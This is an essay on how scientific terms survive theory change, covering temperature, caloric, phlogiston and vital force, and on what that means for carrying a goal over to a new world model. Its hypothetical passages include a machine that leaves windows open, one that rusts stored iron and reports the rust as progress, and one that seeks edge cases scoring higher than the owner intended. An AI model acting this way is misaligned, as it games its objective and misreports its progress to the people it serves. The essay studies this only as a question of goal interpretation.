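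T can even be negative. Suppose ten atoms are fixed in a magnetic field. Each has a spin, which makes it a tiny magnet that can point with the field or against it, and pointing against it takes more energy. There is one arrangement with no atoms against the field, and there are 10 with one, 45 with two, and 252 with five. Up to this point, entropy rises with energy and T is positive. Beyond five, the number of arrangements falls, to 210 with six atoms against the field, 120 with seven, and one with all ten. Adding energy now lowers the entropy, so ∂S/∂E is negative, and T is negative too.

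Physicists count a system at negative temperature as hotter than anything at a positive temperature, not colder than absolute zero. It gains entropy by giving energy away, so it will warm any ordinary body it touches. Physicists have been producing such states with atomic nuclei in crystals since the 1950s. The textbook identity of temperature with mean molecular kinetic energy cannot describe them, because kinetic energy is never negative.

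In 2019 the international body responsible for units redefined the kelvin by giving the Boltzmann constant, k, an exact value of 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The old definition assigned exactly 273.16 K to the temperature at which ice, liquid water and vapour can exist together. Because heavy water freezes at a slightly higher temperature, the standard had to specify how much deuterium the water contained. The new definition doesn't depend on water, and ordinary thermometers read the same as before. The new definition does not equate temperature with molecular motion, because k also appears in the equations for radiation and spins.

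### Many kinds of temperature or one

Philosophers call a property multiply realised if different things have it because of different underlying properties. Putnam introduced the idea in the 1960s to argue that pain is not a particular brain state, since people and reptiles can both feel pain despite having very different brains. In 1993 Lawrence Sklar made a similar argument about temperature. If temperature is one thing in a gas and another in radiation, Nagel's bridge law seems to have no single property to link it to.

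Jaegwon Kim answers such arguments by reducing the property separately for each kind of system. Temperature in gases would have one reduction and temperature in radiation another, and no further reduction would be needed. Te Vrugt and colleagues reply with the case of a box of gas in equilibrium with radiation. The gas and the radiation are in equilibrium because they have the same temperature, and this explanation is lost if "temperature" names a different property in each. This seems a decisive reply to Kim, at least for temperature.

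John Bickle argues that multiple realisation cannot prevent reduction. Countless arrangements of the same molecules have the same average energy, so temperature is multiply realised even within one gas, yet everyone agrees, he says, that temperature has been reduced. Te Vrugt and colleagues object that not everyone agrees, and that Bickle discusses only gases. Tarun Menon and Craig Callender point out that any account of reduction which excludes multiply realised properties would rule out reducing thermodynamics from the start. Te Vrugt and colleagues accept this consequence and conclude that thermodynamics has not been reduced and is a fundamental theory.

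Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010) defend Nagel's model in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, arguing that its supposed difficulties either disappear on closer inspection or are open philosophical questions that do not refute it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they do not consider multiple realisation a problem for Nagelian reduction. Dizadji-Bahmani (2012), in *Neo-Nagelian reduction a statement, defence, and application*, takes the same view of his own revised model. But when he applies the model to two recent derivations of the second law of thermodynamics, he finds them only partially successful. The gas law is an easy case, and physicists have not yet reduced the rest of thermodynamics as successfully.

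Needham rejects the reduction of temperature, but one of his points helps its defenders. Many critics assume that a bridge law must work in both directions, so that a thing has temperature T if and only if its molecules have a certain average energy. Nagel's derivation of the gas law requires only that *if* a gas in equilibrium has temperature T, then its molecules have an average energy of (3/2)kT. Radiation is not a counterexample to this conditional. Multiple realisation therefore refutes the textbook identity without affecting the derivation.

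Needham has two other objections. One is that a bridge law is a substantial claim about the world, so the reducing theory is mechanics plus the bridge law, and this combined theory already contains the word "temperature". The other is that the textbook claim is circular. It holds only for a gas in equilibrium, and physicists describe equilibrium by the Boltzmann distribution, a formula for how energy is distributed among molecules. The number of molecules with energy U is proportional to e^(−U/kT), where T is the temperature that the reduction was supposed to explain.

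The charge of circularity seems too strong. In Needham's own account, physicists first show that the number is proportional to e^(βU), where β is an unknown constant, and then use thermodynamics only to identify β as −1/kT. A reductionist can therefore describe equilibrium with β and introduce temperature only in the last step. But that step relies on a bridge law, so Needham's other objection still applies.

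Lewis would have answered that if "temperature" is defined by its role, the bridge law is no extra assumption, just as identifying the biologists' hormone with a particular substance was not. *Reductive Aspects of Thermal Physics*, a Cambridge thesis, takes a similar approach. The laws of thermodynamics specify what temperature does, and the task is to find a quantity in statistical mechanics (the theory that explains heat by the statistics of very many particles) that does it. The obvious candidate is the quantity in the general definition, which is the same for gases, radiation and spins. On this view, temperature has only one realisation in statistical mechanics, though it has many in mechanics. Te Vrugt and colleagues suggest black holes as a possible exception, since they might have a temperature but no microscopic parts to count, though this is disputed.

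Both sides agree that rooms have temperatures. If te Vrugt and colleagues are right that thermodynamics is fundamental, temperature has a more secure standing than reductionists give it. Both sides also accept that "temperature" and "average kinetic energy of the molecules" are not two names for the same thing, which is the important result for someone with a thermostat.

### Deriving a corrected theory

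Nagel's model has a problem even where no bridge law is needed. His example of such a reduction was the derivation of Galileo's law of falling bodies from Newton's theory. According to Galileo's law, a body near the ground falls with constant acceleration, but according to Newton's theory, its acceleration increases very slightly as it approaches the centre of the Earth. Because the two contradict each other, Galileo's law does not validly follow from Newton's theory.

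In 1967 Kenneth Schaffner proposed amending Nagel's account of reduction so that scientists derive a corrected version of the old theory. The corrected version must predict more accurately than the original and explain both why the original was wrong and why it worked as well as it did. The two versions must also be strongly analogous, which can simply mean that their numerical predictions are very close. Schaffner's main example was from optics, where Arnold Sommerfeld had to modify Augustin Fresnel's laws of reflected light to derive them from electromagnetic theory. Nagel later accepted that reductions may involve approximation.

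Thermodynamics also needs correcting in this way. Its second law implies that heat never passes by itself from a colder body to a hotter one. In statistical mechanics, such a flow is possible but extremely unlikely. As *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) remarks, strict universal laws do not follow from a statistical theory. Physicists can instead hope to derive a law about what almost always happens.

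The correction can affect temperature itself. *Reducing Thermodynamics to Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics* (2022) examines a version of the theory in which physicists sort the possible states of a gas into groups and give every state in a group the same temperature. Temperature defined this way only approximates thermodynamic temperature, unless the groups are so small that grouping the states serves no purpose.

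Survival therefore usually includes some revision. Schaffner's "strongly analogous" is as vague as Lewis's "near enough", because Schaffner doesn't say how strong the analogy must be. Needham offers some help. Following the physicist Pierre Duhem, he thinks we should read a scientific claim together with the margin of error its author accepted. Kepler held that planets move in ellipses, but he based this on observations accurate to two or three minutes of arc and claimed no more precision than that. Newton's theory corrected Kepler by implying that the orbits were not perfect ellipses, but it did not make nonsense of what he had said.

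Someone who asks for a room at 20 °C would normally be content with anything between 19 and 21. If a new theory revises the true value by a millionth of a degree, the instruction has not changed in any way that person would care about. The person who sets a goal can say how much error is acceptable, so goals have a standard for how close is close enough, which theories often lack.

### Caloric

The history of heat also includes an elimination. In the 1780s Lavoisier attributed heat to a weightless fluid whose particles repel one another. The fluid flowed from hot bodies to cold ones and made things expand by pushing their particles apart. In 1787 he and his colleagues named it caloric. Philosophers call caloric a posit, an entity that a theory introduces to explain something already observed.

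Caloric theory worked well. Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to correct Newton's calculation of the speed of sound, and Sadi Carnot relied on it in his 1824 theory of the ideal engine. Larry Laudan later cited it as a successful theory whose central term referred to nothing. Its main weakness was the assumption that caloric can be neither created nor destroyed. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon produced heat for as long as the boring continued, as if the metal held an endless supply. His contemporaries disputed the experiment, and caloric theory survived for some decades. James Joule's work towards the middle of the nineteenth century helped to displace it, and in 1850 Rudolf Clausius showed that much of the theory could be kept if the conservation of energy replaced the conservation of heat.

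Physicists dropped "caloric" but kept "heat" and "temperature", partly because Lavoisier had separated the words. He thought it confusing to use "heat" for both the sensation of warmth and its cause, so he called the cause, a supposed fluid, "caloric". When physicists stopped believing in the fluid, they could discard its name without denying that fires are hot. If he had called the fluid "heat", they would probably have said that heat is not a fluid rather than that it does not exist.

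Physicists could also have kept "caloric" as a name for whatever warms things and makes them expand. If they had, they would now say that caloric is a form of energy. A simple causal theory seems to imply that the word meant this all along. But the calorists' explanations required a conserved fluid. Energy is not a fluid and heat is not conserved, so causal descriptivism implies, as the physicists concluded, that there was no caloric.

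A householder in 1800 who wanted to keep caloric from leaving his house would have sealed the gaps around his windows, and the house would have stayed warmer. Strictly speaking, caloric does not exist, but his methods worked because the theory was right about which way heat flows and what slows it down. A machine that took the goal literally might leave the windows open, because a substance that does not exist cannot leave the house. The goal of keeping phlogiston out of a room is always met for the same reason.

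### Holding a room at 20 °C

In room air at 20 °C (about 293 K), the average kinetic energy per molecule is about 6.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The definition based on this energy and the general definition give the same temperature, so a machine using either would run the heater at the same times. So would a machine that relied on a mercury thermometer and had no model of molecules. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, uses heat as an example in discussing how a goal should carry over to a new world model.

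If the designer of de Blanc's machine had defined temperature by 1/T = ∂S/∂E, the machine would still have had a temperature to control after it adopted quantum physics, which also includes energy and entropy. But the designer could have done this only because someone had already found the more general definition. An engineer in 1850 would have had to rely on thermometers and common beliefs about temperature.

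The choice of definition starts to matter outside ordinary rooms. Suppose engineers want to test a satellite in an airless chamber and tell a machine to keep the chamber at 20 °C. If the machine defines temperature as the average kinetic energy of the molecules in the space around the satellite, it has nothing to average. If it uses the general definition, it can bring the walls to 20 °C and let their radiation bring the satellite to the same temperature, which is what the engineers wanted. The kinetic definition causes a bigger problem when a laboratory wants to keep a crystal just above absolute zero. Because of zero-point motion, the machine would always measure the crystal as too warm and keep trying to cool it.

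In a crystal with nuclear spins at a negative temperature, the atoms may be vibrating as they normally would at 20 °C. A machine that measured only kinetic energy would find nothing wrong. One that used the general definition would find different temperatures for the vibrations and the spins, and would conclude that the crystal as a whole did not yet have a temperature. The instruction does not specify what the machine should do next. Someone who wants to handle the crystal probably cares about the vibrations, while a physicist studying the spins may want to keep the two temperatures apart for as long as possible.

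Chua argues that the four methods no longer agree for objects that move past us at close to the speed of light. For example, a room at 20 °C might be on a spaceship that passes the Earth at six-tenths of the speed of light. Physicists who extend the ideal engine to this case get a temperature relative to the Earth of either about −39 °C or about 93 °C, depending on how they divide the exchanged energy between heat and work. A thermometer travelling with the room still reads 20 °C. The radiation gives different temperatures in different directions, so physicists can no longer read a single temperature from it.

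Chua suggests two ways to respond. Physicists could stop treating temperature as physically significant, as many have done with simultaneity, because temperature is well defined only for an observer at rest relative to the body. Or they could accept that there are several relativistic temperatures, each of which fits some of what we believed about the old one. This would be a case of splitting. Neither response would give the ship's passengers a reason to adjust the thermostat, since they are at rest relative to the room and all four methods agree for them.

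## Phlogiston and oxygen

Phlogiston is the standard example of elimination. Johann Becher and Georg Stahl developed the theory in the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries, and a century later most chemists had concluded that phlogiston did not exist. Laudan cited both phlogiston and caloric because each was a posit of a successful theory.

### What the theory explained

According to phlogiston theory, anything that can burn contains phlogiston, and burning releases it, often as flame, and leaves ash behind. Metals contain it too. When heated in air, many metals turn into a powder then called a calx and now called an oxide, so chemists concluded that a metal is a calx combined with phlogiston. Rusting is a slower form of the same process, and smelting reverses it. Charcoal burns away almost completely, so it must be rich in phlogiston. When a smelter heats charcoal with ore, the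 phlogiston passes into the ore and turns it into metal. A candle in a sealed jar goes out because the air can absorb only a limited amount of phlogiston.

Chemists also used phlogiston to explain acidity, breathing and the growth of plants, as the science writer Philip Ball notes. The geologist James Hutton thought that plants took in sunlight and fixed it as phlogiston, some of which ended up underground as coal. If we read "energy" for "phlogiston", much of this is right. The theory also treated rusting and burning as the same sort of process, as modern chemists do, although the two look nothing alike.

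### The weight of a calx

A metal gets heavier when it turns into a calx, although phlogiston theory held that it lost phlogiston in the process. According to Rivat's *How theoretical terms effectively refer* (2025), chemists commonly explained the gain by assuming that phlogiston was lighter than air, so that losing it would make the metal weigh more. They had no independent way to test this assumption.

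In 1774 Priestley focused sunlight on the red calx of mercury and collected the gas that came off. He found it "five or six times better than common air" for breathing and for burning things. He reasoned that ordinary air already contained some phlogiston, while the new gas, which he called dephlogisticated air, contained none and so could absorb more.

Lavoisier used the same calx to run the reaction in both directions. He heated mercury for days in a closed volume of air. Red calx formed on the metal, the volume of air shrank, and the remaining air put out a flame. When he heated the calx more strongly, it turned back into mercury and gave off Priestley's gas, which he later named oxygen.

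Modern atomic weights can be used to calculate what someone repeating the experiment should find. If 100 grams of mercury turn completely into calx, the calx weighs about 108 grams. The added 8 grams are oxygen taken from the air, roughly six litres of it. Strong heating then gives back the 100 grams of mercury and the six litres of gas.

A phlogiston lighter than air cannot explain why 100 grams of mercury gains 8 grams when heated in air. A balloon can lighten its basket by at most the weight of the air it displaces, and a litre of air weighs about 1.2 grams. Even if phlogiston weighed nothing, it would have to fill more than six and a half litres to account for the gain, but the mercury fits in two teaspoons.

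Mercury calx posed another problem for the phlogiston theory. When smelters made iron or lead, chemists could say that the charcoal supplied the phlogiston. But mercury calx turns back into metal when heated without charcoal, so it was unclear where the metal's phlogiston came from.

The theory could still accommodate these results, because a chemist could say that a metal gives off phlogiston and absorbs part of the air at the same time. But if weight is conserved in every reaction, the weight the metal gains must come from outside it. Rivat adds that Lavoisier's side burned sulphur and phosphorus in closed vessels with limited amounts of air and water, which gave them better evidence about what was exchanged and in which direction. Once chemists accepted that burning things take in oxygen, they no longer needed phlogiston to explain combustion.

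### Does "phlogiston" name oxygen?

On a simple causal theory of reference, "phlogiston" names oxygen, and Stahl mistakenly thought that oxygen leaves burning things rather than entering them.

Devitt, for instance, held that a theoretical term refers to the aspects of reality that prompted its use. Cummiskey replied that oxygen prompted the use of "phlogiston", so on this view the term would refer to oxygen. Devitt then suggested that the aspect must be an appropriate one, but this does not help without an account of what makes an aspect appropriate. Adding a general category, as defenders of the causal theory do to deal with the qua problem, is not enough either, because Stahl's followers meant "phlogiston" to name a new kind of substance, and oxygen was also a new kind of substance.

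Causal descriptivists respond by making the supposed mechanism part of what fixes the reference. Berent Enç argued in 1976 that we believe in an unobservable thing only because it would explain something, and that it can explain anything only if we suppose that it has certain properties and produces its effects in a certain way. In an example Hao adapts from Enç, a gardener finds his lettuces destroyed and names whatever did it "Snowwhite". The next morning his teacup is broken. Unless he has inferred something about Snowwhite, perhaps from teeth marks or footprints, he has no basis for saying whether Snowwhite broke the cup.

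In 1980, Robert Nola proposed that people who introduce such a term believe the thing has a particular causal power, which produces the observed effects in particular circumstances. Stathis Psillos requires the thing to cause the phenomena in the way the description says. Cummiskey thinks scientists usually describe the mechanism with a metaphor, which leaves later scientists room to work out the details. For example, physicists who posited an optical aether thought light travelled through something like a liquid, but didn't know in which respects it was like one. The metaphor for phlogiston was of a substance coming out of burning objects. No such substance comes out of all of them, so on any of these accounts "phlogiston" referred to nothing.

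As Psillos recognises, it is hard to decide how much to put in the description. If it contains too little, "phlogiston" refers to oxygen again, but too much detail may leave even "electron" referring to nothing. Early physicists believed that an electron always has a definite position and momentum, which quantum mechanics contradicts. If that belief helped to fix the reference of "electron", their word referred to nothing, as Stahl's "phlogiston" did.

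Raatikainen thinks the causal theory never needed repair. As he reads Kripke, the important causal links run from one speaker to the next, and whoever introduces a word may do so with a description alone. "Jack the Ripper" meant roughly whoever committed certain murders. If a different person had committed each of them, there would have been no Jack the Ripper. Similarly, "phlogiston" meant roughly the substance that burning things give off, and there is no such substance.

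This is a fair defence of Kripke, but it leaves the critics with most of what they wanted, because a description alone determines what, if anything, "phlogiston" refers to. Raatikainen also objects that causal descriptivism inherits any problem the causal theory has. He has in mind the version associated with Lewis and Frederick Kroon, in which a speaker thinks of a name's bearer as whatever stands in the right causal relation to the speaker's use of the name. Kroon himself was among those who raised phlogiston as a problem for the causal theory. The objection seems right about that version, since oxygen might still be what stands in "the right causal relation" to uses of "phlogiston". It does not affect the views of Nola, Cummiskey or Psillos, who add a mechanism that oxygen does not fit.

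Two recent proposals concern how much description is needed to fix a term's reference. Rivat counts only the description that falls within the range where a theory's predictions have proved accurate. Ernest Rutherford inferred from scattered particles that atoms have a small, heavy, charged centre, but his experiments could not show what that centre was made of. Rivat therefore thinks that "atomic nucleus" referred to the compact charge, and that the idea of the nucleus as a single point played no part in fixing its reference. Phlogiston chemists had clear evidence that burning involves an exchange of something. They could have referred successfully to a "principle of combustion" if they had left open whether burning things emit or absorb it. The claim that burning things emit it went beyond the evidence, and "phlogiston" failed to refer because that claim was central to its meaning.

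This test is attractive because people can apply it before a theory is overthrown. A cautious chemist in 1770 could have noticed that nobody had good evidence about the direction of the exchange. But Rivat takes a term's central description as given. If someone insisted that the exchange was central and emission was a detail, "phlogiston" would pass the test. Lewis faced the same problem when some platitudes seemed to matter more than others.

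Hao proposes that the description that fixes a term's reference should list the thing's causal properties and include instructions for the experiment in which it showed them. Early physicists knew how to build a cloud chamber, a device in which passing particles leave visible tracks, and one built to their instructions would still detect electrons. At the coarse resolution of such a device, electrons can be treated as having a definite position and momentum, so the old description remains true of them in that setting. But no experimental conditions, however carefully specified, make it true that burning things release phlogiston. Hao can therefore keep electrons and reject phlogiston, although in this account too someone has to decide which causal properties belong in the description.

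### Priestley's jar

The phrase "dephlogisticated air" is a harder case. Priestley used it to mean air that had lost its phlogiston, and since phlogiston does not exist, no air fits that description. Yet he had a jar of gas in front of him, and when he reported that a candle burned in it with "an amazing strength of flame", he seems to have been reporting a fact about oxygen.

Philip Kitcher's solution, published in 1993, is that Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air" referred on some occasions and not on others. On his account, it referred to oxygen when Priestley meant the gas he had isolated in the experiment he was describing, but to nothing when he meant whatever fitted the phlogiston theory's description.

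The philosopher Christina McLeish objects that nothing could settle which uses are which. We might classify them by what makes most sense to us, but then Priestley's success would depend on what modern chemists have in mind. We might appeal to facts that don't depend on anyone's beliefs, such as what was in the jar, but this brings back the qua problem, because the contents of the jar belonged to many kinds. Or we might ask what Priestley would have said if he had learned modern chemistry. It is doubtful that this question has an answer, and even if it does, McLeish sees no reason why the answer should determine what he referred to in 1774.

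Hao defends a version of Kitcher's distinction with an example adapted from Keith Donnellan. The chairman of a teetotallers' union hears that someone at its annual party is drinking a martini, and asks his informant to bring him the man. The informant made up the story, so he brings a guest at random. When the chairman then says he should fine the man drinking a martini, he is referring to the guest in front of him, even though the description is false. Before the experiment, Priestley used his phrase as the chairman did in his first request, to refer to whatever fitted the description. Once he had the gas, he could use the phrase to refer to what was in the jar, even though the theory behind it was wrong.

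This works for the clear cases. Priestley identified the gas by how he made it and how it affected breathing and burning, which also helps to narrow down the kind he meant. But he would sometimes have described the gas and explained its behaviour by phlogiston at the same time. Hao admits that some uses may remain ambiguous, and McLeish's objection still applies to those.

Goals can be easier to interpret than isolated remarks because we can often ask what someone wanted the thing for. If one of Priestley's contemporaries had asked for dephlogisticated air to help a patient breathe, a modern doctor could supply oxygen without deciding which kind of reference the request involved.

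### What phlogiston theory got right

The two theories describe the same events in opposite terms, and Ball calls phlogiston theory the mirror image of oxygen theory.

| Event | Phlogiston theory | Oxygen theory |
|---|---|---|
| Charcoal burns | It gives off phlogiston | It combines with oxygen |
| Iron rusts | It slowly gives off phlogiston | It slowly combines with oxygen |
| A smelter heats ore with charcoal | Phlogiston passes from the charcoal to the ore | Oxygen passes from the ore to the charcoal |
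| A candle goes out in a sealed jar | The air can take no more phlogiston | The air has too little oxygen left |

Ladyman (2009), in *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism*, argues that phlogiston theory described the causal structure of the world correctly to some extent, and that some of its central terms can be regarded as referring. Schurz, in *Preservation of Empirical Success and Intertheoretical Correspondence*, argues more formally for a similar conclusion. He notes that the theory succeeded in four areas: the burning of organic material, the calcination of metals, the formation of salts when metals dissolve in acid, and the reversal of calcination and salt formation.

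Schurz's argument starts from the way a theoretical description can connect different experiments. Let φ(x) mean that a metal x is rich in phlogiston. In each set of circumstances Aᵢ, such as heating the metal in air or putting it in acid, the theory gives a test for φ, which is whether some observable reaction Rᵢ occurs:

Aᵢ → (φ(x) ↔ Rᵢ).

If a metal forms a calx in air, it counts as rich in phlogiston, and a chemist can use the theory to predict, without first testing the metal in acid, that it will form a salt there. Observations of metals in air do not by themselves show what metals will do in acid, so the prediction also depends on the description φ.

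Suppose that a later theory makes the same predictions, and also uses a theoretical description of the metal to get from one experiment to the other. Schurz proves that, given some fairly mild further conditions, the later theory contains a description φ* that matches the old one wherever the old theory succeeded:

A → (φ(x) ↔ φ*(x)),

where A covers all those circumstances. Being rich in phlogiston corresponds to being electropositive, which means tending to give up electrons. Losing phlogiston corresponds to giving up electrons to another atom, as a metal does when it combines with oxygen.

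The proof needs at least two kinds of experiment linked by the same description, so it does not apply to a theory that invents a new cause for each event, such as one that explains every surprise by saying that some power wanted it to happen. The proof also gives no counterpart to the word "phlogiston" by itself. According to Schurz, the theory succeeded because of the phrases "rich in phlogiston" and "release of phlogiston", and the idea of a special substance inside the metal was a mistake about what lay behind them. Similarly, "sunrise" names a real event, although the sun does not rise.

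Schurz says only that the old phrases refer indirectly and can be reassigned to the modern properties without making the successful part of the old theory false. It doesn't follow that Stahl had electrons in mind, and McLeish's complaint about judging past speakers by modern beliefs would apply to anyone who claimed he did. But someone who wants to carry out an old instruction may need only the reassignment.

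### Could chemists have kept phlogiston?

Chemists had good reasons to prefer oxygen, but Chang argues that they did not have to eliminate phlogiston. In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* (2010), Chang suggests that when philosophers cannot make sense of an episode in science, the standard history of it may be wrong. The usual story that phlogiston was quickly and completely defeated may be an example. Ball, drawing on Chang's work, reports that the change was messier and more gradual than conventional accounts imply.

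Some of those who still defended phlogiston had a reasonable complaint. Hutton thought that the French chemists accounted accurately for the weights of the substances when coal burned but did not explain the heat and light. The SHiPS Resource Center, a website on the history of science, quotes him alongside the English translator of Lavoisier's book on chemical names, who still believed in phlogiston as the matter of fire and light. Lavoisier did explain the heat, but he attributed it to caloric, so on this point chemists in the 1790s were choosing between two substances that do not exist.

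Lavoisier was also wrong that combustion always requires oxygen, since hot iron will burn in chlorine. Modern chemists accept his theory only with the correction that other substances can take oxygen's place. Chemists could have corrected phlogiston theory too and kept its name, as they kept "atom", from the Greek for "uncuttable", after physicists had split atoms. The online essay *lost in innovation the case of phlogiston*, which relies on Chang, claims that dropping phlogiston delayed chemists' understanding of energy and electrons by decades. That is hard to establish, because nobody knows what chemists would have done with phlogiston if they had kept it.

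It is also unclear what "phlogiston" would have named if chemists had kept the word. Hutton's phlogiston resembles the energy that coal stores, while Schurz's correspondence concerns the electrons that a metal gives up. The phlogistonists never agreed on a single system that would decide between the two, so chemists might well have had to split the word. Chang's view that they could have kept it still seems right, but they would have had to change its meaning more than they changed that of "water".

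### A store of metal

Suppose the owner of a warehouse full of iron left instructions in 1770 to maximise the phlogiston in the metal, and a machine now has to carry them out.

If "phlogiston" names nothing, as causal descriptivists hold, the warehouse contains none of it whatever the machine does, so the machine has no reason to mend a leaking roof. If it also has the minor goal of saving money, it will now act on that goal alone and may sell the iron.

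If "phlogiston" means whatever causes combustion, the machine should get as much oxygen into the metal as it can, and the best way is to let the iron rust. A tonne of iron takes up about 430 kilograms of oxygen when it turns into ordinary iron oxide, so the machine might spray the iron with salt water and report the rust as progress. The owner would have called the rust a calx with no phlogiston left in it.

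If "rich in phlogiston" corresponds to a tendency to give up electrons, the machine should keep the iron from oxidising. It would mend the roof, oil the metal and heat any rust with charcoal to turn it back into iron. A phlogistonist would have approved of these measures, and the owner would have iron to sell.

This reading also has limits, because the correspondence holds only in the circumstances where phlogiston theory worked. A machine that took "unoxidised" to mean free of oxygen might store the iron in chlorine, which would corrode it without adding any oxygen. One that tried to make the metal as electropositive as possible might replace the iron with sodium, which gives up electrons far more readily and reacts violently with water. A machine told to maximise something has reason to look for such cases, since they may score higher than anything the owner had in mind.

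The owner could have avoided the problem by asking the machine to keep the iron from turning into calx. People could recognise a calx by sight, and still could after they changed their minds about what it was. The original instruction depended on a theory the owner didn't need, since he only wanted sound metal. A chemist who wanted to bottle and study phlogiston itself would have had to give up the search.

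## Élan vital and life

Biologists gave up the vital force but kept the word "life" for what it was supposed to explain, much as physicists dropped caloric and kept the word "heat". Vitalists agreed that physics and chemistry could not fully account for living things, but they did not all believe in the same vital force. In the early nineteenth century, some chemists thought that only a vital force could make the compounds found in plants and animals. In his 1907 lectures, *The Science and Philosophy of the Organism*, the biologist Hans Driesch argued that something he called entelechy guides the growth of each embryo. That year the French philosopher Henri Bergson proposed the élan vital, or vital impetus, to explain evolution.

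People often confuse Bergson's idea with Driesch's. Bergson's impetus is a single thing that all organisms share. In his account, it passes from generation to generation through the reproductive cells, divides as species diverge, and causes the inherited variations that build up into new species. One of his main arguments was that molluscs and vertebrates evolved similar eyes separately. He thought that if evolution were only an accumulation of accidents, this would be as unlikely as two people wandering at random and tracing identical paths. Biologists reply that natural selection preserves accidents that improve sight, so the two lines could reach similar eyes through different accidents. The eyes do differ in detail. An octopus's nerve fibres run behind its retina, while ours run in front and leave a blind spot where they pass through.

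Bergson doubted that each organism could have a vital principle of its own. An animal begins as part of its mother's body, and its own cells are partly independent of it, so he saw no clear place for such a principle to begin or end. Driesch, by contrast, held that each organism had its own entelechy, and he thought he could prove from experiments that it existed.

### Wöhler's urea

In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler tried to make the salt ammonium cyanate and got urea, which chemists had previously obtained only from animals. According to a common story, this proved that chemists could make organic compounds without a vital force, and vitalism collapsed. A magazine article from IUPAC, the international union of chemists, says the synthesis "played a key role in the demise of the vitalistic theory".

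*The Death of Vitalism and the Birth of Organic Chemistry* (Ramberg, 2000) shows that chemists at the time reacted differently. Wöhler had wanted to know whether the same elements in the same proportions could form different substances. His former teacher, Jakob Berzelius, was struck mainly that a salt had turned into something with none of the properties of a salt. In 1824 Wöhler had already reported making another natural product, oxalic acid, which occurs in rhubarb. Wöhler also pointed out to Berzelius that his starting materials came from organic matter, so a believer in vital forces could say that something organic had survived in them. The physiologist Johannes Müller doubted that urea was truly organic. In 1837 Berzelius wrote 26 pages on the difference between organic and inorganic chemistry for his textbook, in which he defended a vital force and did not mention urea.

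Ramberg thinks Wöhler probably did have vitalism in mind, because he kept calling his urea "artificial", but Wöhler did not say so in the paper. The earliest known published version of the story is in Hermann Kopp's history of chemistry from the 1840s. Kopp claimed only that the synthesis had destroyed the distinction between organic and inorganic compounds. Wöhler's former student Hermann Kolbe told a longer version in an 1854 textbook, which became the model for later textbooks. The death of the vital force became more prominent as others retold the story.

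Wöhler's synthesis of urea could show at most that urea does not need a vital force. A vitalist could reply that other compounds need one, or that the force does something other than make compounds. Driesch took the second position some seventy years later. His argument was about how an animal gets its shape, so chemists could not have answered it by synthesising more compounds.

### Half an embryo

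In the late nineteenth century, August Weismann and Wilhelm Roux proposed that an egg contains a complicated structure that splits as the cells divide, giving each cell the portion for its own part of the body. In 1888 Roux killed one of the first two cells of a frog embryo with a hot needle. The other cell grew into half an embryo, as the theory predicted.

Driesch had attended Weismann's lectures as a student, according to *From Machine-Theory to Entelechy*. In 1891 he tried a similar experiment on sea urchins, whose eggs survive rough treatment. He shook embryos at the two-cell stage hard enough to kill one cell or to separate the two. At first a surviving cell developed as half an embryo, with eight cells arranged in a hemisphere when a normal embryo would have had sixteen cells. By the evening it had about two hundred cells, and the edge of the hemisphere had begun to curl inwards. The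 next morning a small but complete sphere was swimming in the dish. Driesch still expected half a gut to form, but the embryo became a whole larva, normal except for its size. A single cell from the four-cell stage could also produce a whole larva.

He then pressed eggs between glass plates, so that the first eight cells formed a flat sheet instead of two rings of four. The nuclei now had different neighbours from those in a normal embryo. If each division had distributed pieces of a fixed plan, the embryos should have been badly disordered, but the eggs developed into normal larvae.

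Roux's half-embryos probably resulted from his method of killing one cell and leaving it in place. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, Jesse Francis McClendon showed in 1910 that frog cells also produce whole embryos when separated.

### Why Driesch thought no machine could do this

These experiments refuted Weismann and Roux, but they did not rule out every physical explanation. In 1893 Driesch himself suggested that each tiny part of the egg has a built-in direction, like a magnet. By 1899 he had decided that no physical explanation could work. *Hans Drieschs Argumente für den Vitalismus*, a German study of his arguments, notes that he was also impressed by sea squirts' ability to regenerate.

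Driesch summarised the problem in a formula:

p.v.(X) = f(s, l, E).

Here p.v.(X) is the "prospective value" of a part X, meaning what it actually becomes. It depends partly on the size of the embryo or fragment, s, and the part's position, l. A cell that would have formed one organ in a whole embryo may form a different one in a fragment, because s and l have changed. Prospective value also depends on a constant, E, which stands for what the parts can become, and Driesch wanted to know what E was.

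Driesch considered whether a machine could direct development, meaning by "machine" any arrangement of physical and chemical parts that produces a characteristic result. In some embryos, a fragment from almost anywhere can develop into a whole, provided it is not too small. Each fragment would therefore have to contain the complete machine. But the fragments overlap, so a piece of tissue at the left end of one is in the middle of another and at the right end of a third. The same piece would have to be able to serve as every part of the machine. Driesch called this "a very strange sort of machine indeed" and concluded that it could not exist. He also rejected a purely chemical explanation, partly because the bones of a foot are made of the same material but have different shapes. He concluded that something else had to direct development, and he called it entelechy, a word he took from Aristotle.

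Driesch's argument was reasonable for its time. A watch cut in half does not become two small watches, and nobody had built a machine that could do anything similar. Driesch compared the cells to workmen who can finish a bridge even if some fall ill, because each can do any of the jobs. But his argument worked by ruling out alternatives, so it would fail if he had overlooked one.

Driesch's own evidence also raised a difficulty for entelechy. Some animals, including molluscs, do not form whole embryos from fragments. When one cell of a two-celled frog embryo is killed, the other may form half an embryo if left alone and a whole one if turned over, which lets its contents rearrange. Driesch thought such differences came from how fluid or stiff the egg's contents were. If so, an ordinary physical property could determine whether an embryo became whole, which is what entelechy was supposed to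 explain.

### How biologists came to do without entelechy

No single experiment refuted entelechy, and it is hard to see how one could have. According to *Entelechy and Energy* (2024), Driesch held that entelechy obeys the conservation of energy, is not itself a form of energy, and acts by suspending certain physical and chemical changes. Measuring all the energy going into and out of an embryo would therefore have shown nothing missing, whether or not Driesch was right.

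Biologists found other explanations for what Driesch had attributed to entelechy. Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold discovered that one part of an embryo can cause neighbouring cells to form particular organs. Charles Child proposed that gradients across the embryo guide its development. Lewis Wolpert later revived Driesch's principle that a cell's fate depends on its position, and proposed that cells get information about their position from chemical signals.

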